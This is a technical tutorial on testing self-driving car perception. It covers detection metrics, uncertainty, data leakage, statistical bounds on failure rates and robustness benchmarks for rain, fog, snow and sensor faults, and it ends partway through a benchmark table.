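# Testing self-driving perception: unfamiliar conditions, near misses, failure analysis and calibrated uncertainty

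## What is tested: from sensors to braking

In a self-driving car, hardware and software monitor the road, choose manoeuvres, and steer, accelerate and brake. Perception turns sensor readings into a description of what is around the car and where. Testing perception means comparing that description with what was really there, then checking whether the errors changed what the car did.

Many self-driving systems work in stages. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) lists four: perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception is further divided into sensing, detection and tracking. Other systems, called end-to-end, use one network trained to go from camera input to planned route. They do the same job, but testers usually have fewer intermediate outputs to inspect.

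### One pedestrian, stage by stage

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h) and a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead.

A camera records edges, colour and light, which is enough to tell a person from a post, but it gives her distance only indirectly. Lidar times the echoes of laser pulses to locate her accurately in three dimensions, but it returns few points and typically reaches only 50–150 metres. Radar reaches 200–300 metres and measures speed directly from the Doppler shift, but it returns even fewer points and locates her less precisely. These figures come from *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a dataset of 1,000 twenty-second drives in Boston and Singapore that researchers still use as a benchmark. Lidar points thin out quickly with distance. A labelled object in nuScenes may contain 12,000 points at 3 metres and at most about 100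 at 80 metres.

The detector produces boxes from these images and points. In *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026), each box has a class with a confidence (the probability attached to the detection), a centre, a size, a heading and a velocity. It also has a variance for each coordinate of the centre and each dimension of the size, and a similar measure of spread for the heading. The detector might output the pedestrian as "pedestrian, 0.85, 40 metres ahead, standard deviation half a metre". Many detectors omit the standard deviation.

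Tracking links the boxes from successive moments into a single track of a moving person, with a speed and a history. A probabilistic tracker gives more weight to measurements with small variances, so an inaccurate measurement with a small variance pulls the track away from the person's actual path.

The predictor then extends the track into several possible futures, such as her crossing or stopping, each with a probability. In the two predictors that Shah and colleagues compared, every future is a series of expected positions, each with a covariance that gives the size and direction of the spread around it. HAICU uses the detector's class probabilities, but Trajectron++ uses only position and motion, so it doesn't account for the 15 per cent chance that the figure is a cyclist.

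The planner of Shah and colleagues uses the spread to define a keep-out zone for the car's centre. The zone is the ellipse that should contain the other road user's centre with a chosen probability, enlarged by the dimensions of both road users. Staying outside it is a chance constraint, a planning rule that keeps the estimated probability of collision below a set limit. A 95 per cent ellipse extends about 2.45 standard deviations from the expected position, which gives a margin of 1.2 metres when the standard deviation is half a metre. If the predictor wrongly outputs a quarter of a metre, the margin shrinks to 0.6 metres and the planner cannot detect the error. The guarantee also applies to each time step separately, not to the whole encounter.

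Last comes braking. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, add two distances: the one covered before the brakes act and the one covered while they do. With speed *s* in km/h, reaction time *r* in seconds and road friction *f*,

stopping distance = *s* × *r* / 3.6 + *s*² / (250 × *f*).

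At 30 mph with a one-second reaction, a comfortable stop takes 25.84 metres on dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75) and 50.72 metres on wet (*f* = 0.25). The car stops about 14 metres short of the pedestrian on the dry road. On the wet road, it reaches her before it can stop unless it brakes harder or swerves. Perception time is part of *r*, and every extra tenth of a second adds 1.3 metres to the stopping distance. If fog delays the first detection until she is 25 metres away, the car can't stop comfortably in time even on the dry road.

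Different perception errors cause different problems later in the system. A missed detection can mean the car doesn't react at all, and a false detection can make it brake unnecessarily. A misplaced bounding box leads to a wrong distance estimate, and a tracking error leads to a wrong prediction of where a person is going.

### The conditions a system is built for, and how they change

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022, since amended), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines the operational design domain as the conditions under which a driving system is specifically designed to function. These include limits on place, weather and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, uses nearly the same wording, taken from the engineering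 standard SAE J3016.

In-distribution data is test data with the same mix of conditions as the training data. It is easily confused with the design domain, which is the set of conditions the developer declares the system is designed for. The training data contains only what the developer happened to collect, so night driving can be part of the design domain but rare in the training data. In the nuScenes dataset, 11.6 per cent of the labelled moments are at night and 19.4 per cent are in rain.

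A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is tested or used. Darkness or bad weather is therefore a shift only for a model trained in other conditions. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) reports that driving models lost, on average, about 31 per cent of their accuracy when the test moved from day to night, and 67 per cent when it moved from night to day.

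Four kinds of shift need separate tests, because they enter the chain at different places.

The first is changed appearance. Fog alters every pixel of the camera image and many lidar points, but the pedestrians in the scene are the same kind of object as before. Researchers call this covariate shift. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) describes it as a change to all the sensor data while the content still belongs to classes the model learned.

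Novel objects are the reverse case, known as semantic shift. The scene looks ordinary but contains a kind of object that was absent from the training data or its labels. The same paper's example is an aeroplane shown to a model trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes.

Road users can also change their behaviour. When a clearly visible pedestrian runs out and turns back halfway, the detector may make no errors while the predictor fails, so a test that scores only bounding boxes will miss this kind of shift. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) tests for it by removing certain manoeuvres from the training data and including them in the test data.

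Finally, the sensors themselves can be faulty. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) lists dead pixels, a broken or dirty lens and overexposure for cameras, and interference or low voltage for radar. A smeared lens can produce much the same picture as fog, but the two need different remedies and are regulated differently. The EU regulation puts hazards from malfunctions under functional safety, and hazards that arise without any fault, such as from fog, rain or a missed detection, under operational safety.

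### Matching detections to people

To count errors, a tester first has to decide which detection belongs to which labelled object. The older method is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It works badly for pedestrians. A person's box is perhaps 60 centimetres wide, so a detection 70 centimetres to one side has no overlap with it and counts as a complete failure, even though a car could well have braked for it. Caesar and colleagues therefore match by the distance between box centres on the ground, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A program usually takes the detections in order of confidence and matches each to the nearest unmatched object of its class within the limit.

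A detection matched to a labelled object is a true positive (TP), and an unmatched detection is a false positive (FP). A labelled object with no matching detection is a miss, or false negative (FN). Precision is the share of detections that are correct, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found, TP / (TP + FN).

Take five labelled pedestrians and six detections, in order of confidence:

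| Confidence | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | true positive | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.90 | true positive | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.80 | false positive | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.60 | true positive | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.40 | true positive | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 0.20 | false positive | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

If the car ignores everything below 0.5, it acts on four detections, three right and one wrong, and misses two pedestrians. With the cut-off at 0.3, it misses only one. Average precision summarises the whole table as the area under the curve of precision against recall. The simplest version adds the precision at each true positive and divides by the number of labelled objects: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.80) / 5 = 0.71. The fifth pedestrian is never detected, so it adds nothing to the sum. Benchmarks differ in how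 they calculate average precision; nuScenes discards the part of the curve where precision or recall is below 10 per cent, then averages over the four distances and ten classes to get mean average precision.

This score has limits that matter for safety. It averages over all cut-offs, while a car uses particular ones. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) therefore also reports raw counts at one setting (confidence of at least 0.3 and a match within 2 metres) and treats recall as the more critical number for vulnerable road users. At the 4-metre limit, a pedestrian placed in the next lane still counts as found. The nuScenes protocol measures the position error of matched boxes separately, and readers should ask for that figure too.

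The least obvious limit concerns which objects are counted. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) notes that nuScenes excludes labelled objects with no lidar or radar return. If that rule were applied to a drive recorded in thick fog, a pedestrian whom neither sensor picked up would be left out of the count instead of being recorded as a miss.

### Scoring an alarm for unfamiliar input

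Some systems include a second kind of detector that scores how unfamiliar each input is. The standard measure of its performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs flagged as the score threshold for flagging changes. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

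The false-alarm rate at 95% recall is the share of familiar inputs that set off the alarm when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. For example, if four familiar frames score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four unfamiliar frames score 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the unfamiliar frame scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs. The AUROC is therefore 0.875, which seems respectable. But catching at least 95% of four unfamiliar frames means catching all four, and a threshold low enough to do that also flags one of the four familiar frames, a false-alarm rate of 25%.

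Neither number depends on how rare unfamiliar input is, and it may be very rare on the road. If 10 frames in 1,000 are unfamiliar, a false-alarm rate of 25 per cent means about 250 false alarms for 10 real ones. Papers also disagree about which class counts as "positive". Some fix the share of familiar inputs accepted at 95 per cent and report how many unfamiliar ones are also accepted. This is a different quantity, but it has the same name.

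### Noise and lack of knowledge

The half-metre standard deviation on the pedestrian's position can have two sources. *UECP* (2026) separates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from sensor noise, the environment and measurement error, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data or gaps in training coverage. A few scattered lidar points leave her position uncertain however good the model is. A model that was not trained on people carrying large umbrellas may get the box wrong even with excellent sensor data.

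To estimate uncertainty from noise, developers usually train the network to output a variance along with each box. For uncertainty from lack of knowledge, a common method is to run several models and measure how much they disagree. Vassilev and colleagues do this with five detectors and call the result a heuristic stand-in for the unknown uncertainty. The network learns the variance from errors on its training data, so nothing ensures that the variance grows when the input is strange.

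The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. *OCCUQ* (2025) acknowledges that in many cases they cannot be separated, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) states that separating them is not crucial, since both can go into one estimate of risk. That seems right for the planner, which uses the total, but less so for whoever has to repair the system, because each kind calls for a different fix. More training data reduces lack of knowledge, but the car needs a better sensor or a lower speed to get more lidar points on a distant pedestrian.

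### Recorded drives and drives that respond

In an open-loop test, the system runs on recorded data, and its actions don't affect the data it receives next. All the detection scores above are open-loop. In a closed-loop test, the car carries out its plan, usually in simulation, and the next sensor reading depends on what it did. Some tests combine the two. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the car moves freely and receives simulated sensor data, but all other road users repeat recorded paths, so a pedestrian keeps walking at the same pace even when the car is very close.

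Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction or recovery. If late detection makes the car brake late, an open-loop test returns the car to the recorded path at the next step, so it doesn't measure the consequences of the delay.

How well open-loop results predict closed-loop results depends on which open-loop score is used. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pairs published results for the same driving systems on both kinds of test. The traditional open-loop score, distance from the human driver's path, had no significant relation to closed-loop driving score across seven systems. (The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36; the seven pairs in its table give about −0.14, which does not change the conclusion.)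 A newer open-loop score, from the NAVSIM benchmark, measures whether the planned path avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress. Its correlation with closed-loop driving score was 0.90 across eight systems.

The comparison covers only eight systems, and the closed-loop score penalises driving too slowly as well as driving unsafely. For that reason, the most cautious system ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop. NAVSIM's collision component alone had a correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop score, partly because nearly all the systems scored above 98 out of 100 on it. A reader interested in collision avoidance would need the collision counts themselves.

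### The order of the work

The tester first measures a baseline in familiar conditions, because a recall of 60 per cent in fog is hard to interpret without knowing whether it was 65 or 95 per cent on a clear day. The tester then compares that baseline with results in bad weather, in darkness and with sensor faults, and then with results on objects absent from training. After finding where perception gets worse, the tester can check whether the system's own alarms go off in those cases, and whether its uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities and error ranges agree with observed frequencies.

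The tester then moves from checking bounding boxes to testing driving encounters, and looks for near misses, in which there was no collision but a measure of danger passed a set threshold. The tester runs the same encounters in closed loop with calibrated and uncalibrated uncertainty to see whether calibration helps the car avoid more collisions, then traces each remaining failure to the stage where it began. After the developer makes a repair, the tester reruns the failed cases, then new cases of the same kind, and then the baseline, since a detector retrained for fog may have become worse in sunshine.

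## Measuring performance in familiar conditions

The baseline comes from conditions within the design domain that the training data covers well. An error in the baseline carries over into every later comparison. Suppose a detector scores well in sunshine partly because it was trained on the test streets. If it is then tested in fog on new streets, the drop in its score combines the effects of the fog and the new streets.

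### From the design domain to a table of conditions

Developers usually state a design domain in sentences, and a tester has to turn them into rows. Suppose a developer declares a shuttle fit for city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and by night, in dry weather and rain, but not in snow. The tester breaks this up into factors, gives each factor a few levels, and decides how to label the drives before looking at any results:

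| Factor | Levels | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Road | residential street, main road, junction | map |
| Speed | up to 30 km/h, 30–50 km/h | vehicle log |
| Light | day, dusk or dawn, night | time and position of the sun |
| Weather | dry, rain | rain sensor, checked against the video |

These levels make 36 combinations, and the rare ones have little data. If rain is as common at night as by day in nuScenes, only about 2.3 per cent of its labelled moments show rain at night, equivalent to three or four of the 150 drives in the validation set. Nine well-chosen combinations can cover every pair of levels, such as night with rain, but they can miss a fault that appears only when three factors combine.

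The tester then notes how much training data each combination has. Combinations with plenty of data make up the baseline, and those with little, perhaps rain at night, belong in the tests of unfamiliar conditions. Combinations without any test drives should stay in the table, marked as untested.

### Separating the test from the training data

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines leakage as a spurious link between input and answer that comes from how people collected or split the data. Leakage gives a model information in training that it will usually lack in use. The most basic way to cause it is to assign individual frames at random to the training and test sets. nuScenes has two labelled frames per second, so this could put a pedestrian in the training set and the same pedestrian, half a second later, in the test set. All frames from a drive therefore have to go in the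 same set. Testers can find remaining near-duplicates by comparing perceptual hashes, short image fingerprints that are similar for similar images.

Separate drives can still use the same streets. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, found that 79 per cent of the validation frames in nuScenes lay within 5 metres of a training frame, as did 45 per cent in Argoverse 2, another driving dataset. They drew new splits by hand, region by region, keeping similar proportions of cities, weather, times of day and types of district in each part. Only about 1 per cent of nuScenes validation frames were then that close to a training frame. With the new splits, the best camera model for mapping lane dividers, road edges and crossings fell from 72.7 to 26.2 mAP on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2.

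Their experiment with near-identical frames suggests why. Training on four times as many frames from nuScenes drives raised scores by as much as 24.9 points on the usual split, but by at most 0.7 on the new one. The extra frames mostly helped the model recognise places.

The parts should be similar because the baseline should measure performance in familiar conditions at unfamiliar places. Holding out whole cities also changes the buildings and road layouts. When Lilja and colleagues did this on nuScenes, the same mapping model averaged only 21.4 mAP. Such a test measures performance under a distribution shift, so it comes after the baseline.

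A detector may score higher when its training and test data share streets, even though the cars and pedestrians on them change. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) trained and tested SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model that also outputs detections, on a geographic split of nuScenes. Its detection score fell from 41.8 to 32.8 mAP, and the collision rate of its planned paths rose from 0.08 to 0.79 per cent. Part of the drop could reflect harder scenes, because the two results come from different test drives, and a model that only detects objects might lose less. *Polymap* (2025), a paper on road mapping, states that shared streets make no difference to detection, since different objects may appear on the same road at different times. The SparseDrive result is evidence against this, so a tester can't safely assume that the loss would be zero.

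Poh and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison on NAVSIM, where 89.6 per cent of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each driving model once on the usual split and once on a geographic one, then scored both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. The three models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when the places were new to them. A model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower. DiffusionDrive had the largest loss: 6.9 points where a training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere.

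Most of this would not have shown up in an ordinary benchmark comparison. When each version of DiffusionDrive was tested on its own test set, the gap was only 2.1 points, probably because the two sets contain different mixes of scenes. Another group got a contrary result when they removed all Pittsburgh drives from one model's training data and found no loss on a test that includes re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues repeated this with two other models on recorded scenes, and both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. It is still unclear whether memorised places also help on re-rendered scenes.

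The right split between training and test data depends on the claim. If a shuttle will only ever drive the streets it trained on, a fair test can use those streets on later days, but a claim about new streets has to be tested on new streets. Testers can also report both results. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) divides the nuScenes validation drives into those inside, partly inside and outside the training area. In the smaller of its two map areas, the outside group scored 54.0 mAP, close to the 54.7 on a fully separate split. A tester who has to use a published split can therefore still get a useful figure from the drives outside the training area.

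### Reporting by class, distance, occlusion and light

Mean average precision gives every class equal weight. Suppose system A scores 0.80 on nine classes and 0.40 on pedestrians, while system B scores 0.75 on all ten. System A has the higher mean, 0.76 against 0.75, although it is much worse at detecting pedestrians.

The results in *Foundation4D* (2026) show how a mean over classes can hide a steeper fall in one of them. Its model uses camera images to predict which 20-centimetre cubes of space are occupied, and by what. The score for each class is the intersection over union of predicted and labelled cubes. In the first 50 metres ahead of the car, the mean over 15 classes is 16.0 per cent and the score for people is 8.3 per cent. Between 50 and 100 metres, the mean is a little over half lower, at 6.9 per cent, but the score for people is nine-tenths lower, at 0.8 per cent. An error of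 one or two cubes removes most of the overlap with an object as small as a person, so a score of 0.8 per cent does not mean that the model missed 99 per cent of people.

Benchmarks also limit the distance at which they score each class. nuScenes counts vehicles out to 50 metres, pedestrians and two-wheelers out to 40, and cones and barriers out to 30, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* explains. The comfortable stop from 30 mph on a wet road, worked out earlier, takes about 51 metres. Even a perfect nuScenes score for pedestrians would not show whether the car can detect them from far enough away to stop comfortably on that road. Stopping distances make better limits for the distance bands, which for this car would be 0–26 metres, 26–51 metres and beyond 51 metres.

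Each object in nuScenes has a visibility level, which records how much of it is visible in the cameras, so a tester can report recall for each level. Someone who steps out between parked cars is barely visible at first, when early braking would help most. The tester should also state which objects the count leaves out. On PAI, a second driving dataset, *Foundation4D* counts only objects visible in the cameras it uses.

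The baseline should include a table that breaks down scores by light and distance together. Vassilev and colleagues found that adverse conditions harmed stop-sign detection more at greater distances, so the overall scores for night and for 40–50 metres can both look acceptable even when detection at that distance at night is poor. Every cell should show the number of objects beside the score, since 90 per cent recall on ten pedestrians is much weaker evidence than 90 per cent on a thousand.

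### Current results on nuScenes

The nuScenes detection score, NDS, combines mAP with five average errors on matched boxes: position, size, heading, velocity and attribute (for example, whether a car is parked or moving). The formula is

NDS = [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))] / 10,

with mAP as a fraction, so mAP carries half the weight. Recent results include two camera-only systems, Foundation4D and its closest rival GeoUP-Joint, and two that add lidar, MV2DFusion and the system in *MambaFusion* (2026):

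| System | Sensors | Drives | mAP | NDS | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoUP-Joint | cameras | validation | 59.2 | 65.3 | *Foundation4D* |
| Foundation4D | cameras | validation | 60.9 | 66.5 | *Foundation4D* |
| MV2DFusion | cameras and lidar | test | 74.5 | 76.7 | *MambaFusion* |
| MambaFusion | cameras and lidar | test | 74.7 | 77.2 | *MambaFusion* |

Foundation4D processes eight labelled frames together, a span of 3.5 seconds. Many of its detections therefore use later images that a car on the road would not yet have. Lilja and colleagues showed that the validation drives also mostly follow streets from the training set.

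MambaFusion loses first place when its NDS is recalculated with the formula. Its five errors (0.248, 0.232, 0.291, 0.221 and 0.118) and its mAP give an NDS of about 76.2, which is a point below the published figure and also below MV2DFusion, whose published numbers agree with the formula. Readers can make this check in a minute whenever a paper lists the five errors. The MambaFusion paper also describes nuScenes matching as a box overlap of 0.5, but the benchmark matches by centre distance.

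Detection is much less accurate at long range than the headline scores suggest. On PAI, Foundation4D scored 52 per cent mAP for five main classes within 64 metres, but 11 per cent between 108 and 200 metres. Scores also depend on which classes are included. Over all distances, the mean was 38.0 per cent for the five main classes and 29.1 per cent for all twelve.

### How many encounters support a claim

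Average precision is calculated over individual detections, but a safety claim requires a failure rate per encounter, where an encounter is one approach to one road user. A failure might be that the system did not detect that person before the car came within stopping distance of them.

Suppose the system has no failures in *n* independent encounters. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5 per cent:

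(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small *p*, *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 100 encounters without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence, the tester needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. One failure in *n* encounters raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester needs about 47,000 encounters, or about 63,000 if there are two failures. If the developer changes the software after a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier encounters tested a different system.

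The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 300 of the 30,000 encounters took place at night, the upper bound on the failure rate for night driving alone is 1 per cent, a hundred times weaker than the overall bound.

### Why frames have to stay with their drives

The 150 validation drives in nuScenes contain about 6,000 labelled frames. If each frame counted as an independent trial, having no failures would put the failure rate below 0.05 per cent. Counting each drive as one trial raises that limit to 2 per cent. Successive frames show the same people in the same light from nearly the same position, so a detector that misses someone in one frame will probably miss them in the next. Frames repeat most when the car waits at a junction, because it keeps recording almost the same scene.

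A standard formula estimates how many independent frames the data is worth. With *m* frames per drive and a correlation *ρ* between failures in two frames of the same drive,

effective number = total frames / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*).

For 6,000 frames, 40 per drive and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 293.

The correlation is usually unknown, and average precision has no simple formula for its error, so testers resample whole drives. A program draws 150 drives at random from a set of 150, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score on all their frames. It does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95 per cent of the scores form the interval. Poh and colleagues used 2,000 rounds. To compare two models, they scored both on the same resampled drives, so that an unusually easy draw helped both equally.

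Resampling whole drives can give a much wider interval for the miss rate than treating pedestrians as independent. Suppose ten drives contain 20 pedestrians each, and the detector misses 20 of the 200, all on one drive. Treating the pedestrians as independent gives a miss rate of 10 per cent with an interval of roughly 6 to 14. Resampling drives gives an interval of 0 to 30 per cent, because the bad drive may appear three times in a sample or not at all. The wider interval is the right one for a tester who wants to predict the next ten drives.

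Resampling doesn't work when the test recorded no failures, because every draw then has a failure rate of zero and the interval runs from zero to zero. The tester should instead use the 3/*n* bound, where *n* is the number of drives. Drives on the same street on the same morning are not independent, so the tester should resample days or places instead of drives. Resampling also doesn't account for luck in training. DiffusionDrive's loss at new places was 6.0 points, with an interval of 4.7 to 7.6 from resampled drives, but the loss also varied from 5.4 to 6.6 across training runs of the same model.

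### When the mix of conditions changes

Suppose a system fails in 1 per cent of encounters in clear weather and 10 per cent in snow. If snow makes up 10 per cent of the test, the overall failure rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%.

If the next test takes place in a harder winter and snow makes up 30 per cent, the rate is

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%.

The rate has almost doubled, although the system has not changed. A change in the mix can also hide a real deterioration. Suppose a new version fails in 1.5 per cent of clear encounters and 12 per cent of snowy ones, and the tester tries it in spring, when 5 per cent of encounters are snowy. Its overall failure rate is 2.0 per cent, which looks like a large improvement on 3.7 per cent, although the new version is worse in both conditions.

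The remedy is to fix a target mix in advance, ideally the one that the developer expects in use, and to weight each encounter by its condition's share in the target divided by its share in the test. To bring the snowy test back to 10 per cent snow, each snowy encounter gets a weight of 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 and each clear one 0.9/0.7 = 1.29. The weighted rate is 1.9 per cent again. (Weighting encounters by how dangerous they were is a separate step, which comes with near misses.)

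Weighting cannot correct for a condition that is missing from the test, such as snow. If snow made up 1 per cent of the test and the target is 10 per cent, each snowy encounter counts ten times, and a single chance failure can change the result substantially. The failure rate for each condition should therefore appear next to the weighted total.

### Detecting a changed mix in road tests

This kind of weighting needs labels, and many differences between two weeks of driving have none. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a way to find these differences and correct for them. The study, from Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company Didi, mainly uses a dataset of about 177,000 road-test segments, each lasting 10 to 15 seconds and including a cut-in by another road user. The researchers kept the driving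 software the same in every comparison, so that differences would come mainly from the traffic and the roads.

A neural network compresses each segment into 64 numbers that describe the movements of the car and other road users and the layout of the road. A second model then uses those numbers to predict which of two periods or regions a segment came from. An accuracy of 50 per cent means it has found no difference. Doubling the amount by which its accuracy exceeds 50 per cent gives a minimum for how far the two mixes of segments differ, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Accuracy was about 53 per cent between weeks in one region and 66.5 per cent between regions in the same week.

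For moderate differences, the method then looks for groups of similar segments in which one period is over-represented. Comparing weeks, Lu and colleagues found more U-turns, more cut-ins by large vehicles, and temporary roadworks that made the car slow down. The method weights each such group by its share in the target period divided by its share in the original period, and gives all other segments a weight of 1. It skips this step when accuracy is clearly above 60 per cent, because the differences are then spread throughout the data, so the step can't be applied to the comparison between regions.

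After reweighting, the event rate from the first week came within 0.96 and 0.50 per cent of the rates observed in two later periods. (These are relative errors: 1 per cent of a 6 per cent rate is 0.06 percentage points.) A second experiment used three consecutive days of general driving, with about 90,000 scenarios a day:

| | Observed event rate | Error of the unadjusted day 1 rate | Error after reweighting |
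|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 1.1485% | 4.21% | 0.63% |
| Day 3 | 1.1764% | 6.49% | 0.97% |

These errors are smaller than the uncertainty in the daily rates themselves. Even if all 90,000 scenarios were independent, a daily rate near 1.1 per cent would have a standard error of about 3 per cent of its value. The differences between the days are only about 1 and 1.5 times their standard errors, so they could be due to chance. When a figure is that uncertain, a correction that comes within 1 per cent of it does so partly by luck. The test on artificial data is more informative because the right answer was known, and there the method removed 71 per cent of the error.

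The events were also moments when a company measure of passenger discomfort passed a threshold, not perception failures. Lu and colleagues' correction assumes that segments with similar numbers have the same expected event rate in both periods, and that every kind of segment in the target period also occurs in the original one. The first assumption is plausible for discomfort, which depends on how vehicles move, but doubtful for missed detections, because the network's inputs include neither weather nor light. A cut-in in fog would get nearly the same numbers as the same cut-in in sunshine, although the detector may fail far more often in the fog. To use the method for perception, a tester would have to add those conditions to the input and would also need an independent record of the road users, since the car's logs would presumably omit any it never detected.

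## Testing in rain, fog, snow, darkness and sensor faults

After measuring the baseline, the tester changes the conditions and records how far performance falls. A program can add fog or noise to the baseline recordings. The streets, road users and labels stay the same, so any loss comes from the change itself, but the fog is only as realistic as the program. Recordings from real bad weather avoid that problem, but their streets, traffic and often cameras differ from the baseline. In simulation or on a test track, the tester can stage the same encounter in dry and wet conditions and let the car react. But the simulator's sensor readings must be realistic, and a track with sprinklers and a dummy pedestrian allows only a few kinds of encounter.

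### Adding fog and snow to recordings

A lidar point has a position and an intensity, which is the strength of the returning echo. Fog weakens the laser pulse on the way out and again on the way back. In the model used by Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, a benchmark for lidar systems, an echo from distance *R* keeps this fraction of its intensity:

e^(−2*αR*),

where *α* is larger in denser fog. If *α* is 0.02 per metre, an echo from a pedestrian 20 metres away keeps 45 per cent of its strength, and one from 40 metres keeps 20 per cent. The droplets also return an echo of their own. Where that echo is stronger than the weakened one from the pedestrian, the program moves the point to the position of the fog echo. The pedestrian loses a point, and a false one appears in the air.

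To simulate snow, the program places random flakes in the path of each laser beam, at a density that depends on the snowfall rate, and calculates the light they reflect and block. To simulate a wet road, it lowers the intensity of points on the ground and deletes those too weak for the sensor to register.

Camera images usually get simpler treatment. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) simulates fog with two settings, thickness and smoothness, neither of which depends on distance. Real fog hides a car at 80 metres well before it hides one at 10 metres, but the simulated fog covers both about equally. The test is therefore least reliable at long range, where late detection matters most for braking. Its three severity levels also don't correspond to any visibility in metres, so a good result cannot support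 a claim such as "works down to 100 metres' visibility".

### Corruption error and resilience rate

Both benchmarks report two summary scores. Corruption error (CE) compares a detector with a reference detector. For each type of corruption, the tester adds up how far each detector falls short of a perfect score at every severity level, then divides one total by the other:

CE = Σ (1 − score) / Σ (1 − reference score).

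Resilience rate (RR) compares the detector with its own performance on clean data:

RR = mean score under the corruption / clean score.

Averaging over all corruption types gives the mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better, and the mean resilience rate (mRR), where higher is better. The two can disagree. This is how two camera detectors performed in artificial snow in the tests by Xie and colleagues, with DETR3D as the reference:

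| | Clean NDS | Mean NDS in snow | RR | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.4224 | 0.1913 | 45.29% | 100% |
| Sparse4D | 0.5438 | 0.2259 | 41.54% | 95.72% |

For Sparse4D, RR is 0.2259 / 0.5438 = 41.54 per cent, and CE is (1 − 0.2259) / (1 − 0.1913) = 95.72 per cent. Sparse4D is the better choice for snowy roads because it detects better in snow, even though it loses a larger share of its clean performance.

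Resilience rate can make a poor detector look good. The highest mRR in the study's main comparison, 76.87 per cent, belonged to a model with a clean NDS of only 0.2622. Its average NDS under corruption was therefore about 0.20, against 0.30 for Sparse4D, whose mRR was 55.04 per cent. Corruption error depends on the reference detector. Kong and colleagues use CenterPoint, a lidar detector, so an mCE of 95 in their benchmark can't be compared with the same score in the camera benchmark.

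### What cameras, lidar and radar lose

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, by Dong, Kang and colleagues, covers the widest range of corruptions among these early benchmarks. It applies 27 corruptions, each with five severity levels, to the driving datasets KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo to make KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. KITTI-C uses only 24 of the corruptions. Four of the 27 imitate weather, and the others imitate sensor noise, motion, distorted objects, and misalignment between cameras and lidar. The two benchmarks described above also include a test set called nuScenes-C, so readers need to check which one a paper's results come from.

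These are mAP scores on Dong and colleagues' nuScenes-C for a camera detector, a lidar detector and one that combines both sensors:

| | Clean | Rain | Snow | Fog | Strong sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer (cameras) | 41.65 | 24.97 | 5.73 | 32.76 | 41.68 |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 59.28 | 56.08 | 55.90 | 43.78 | 54.20 |
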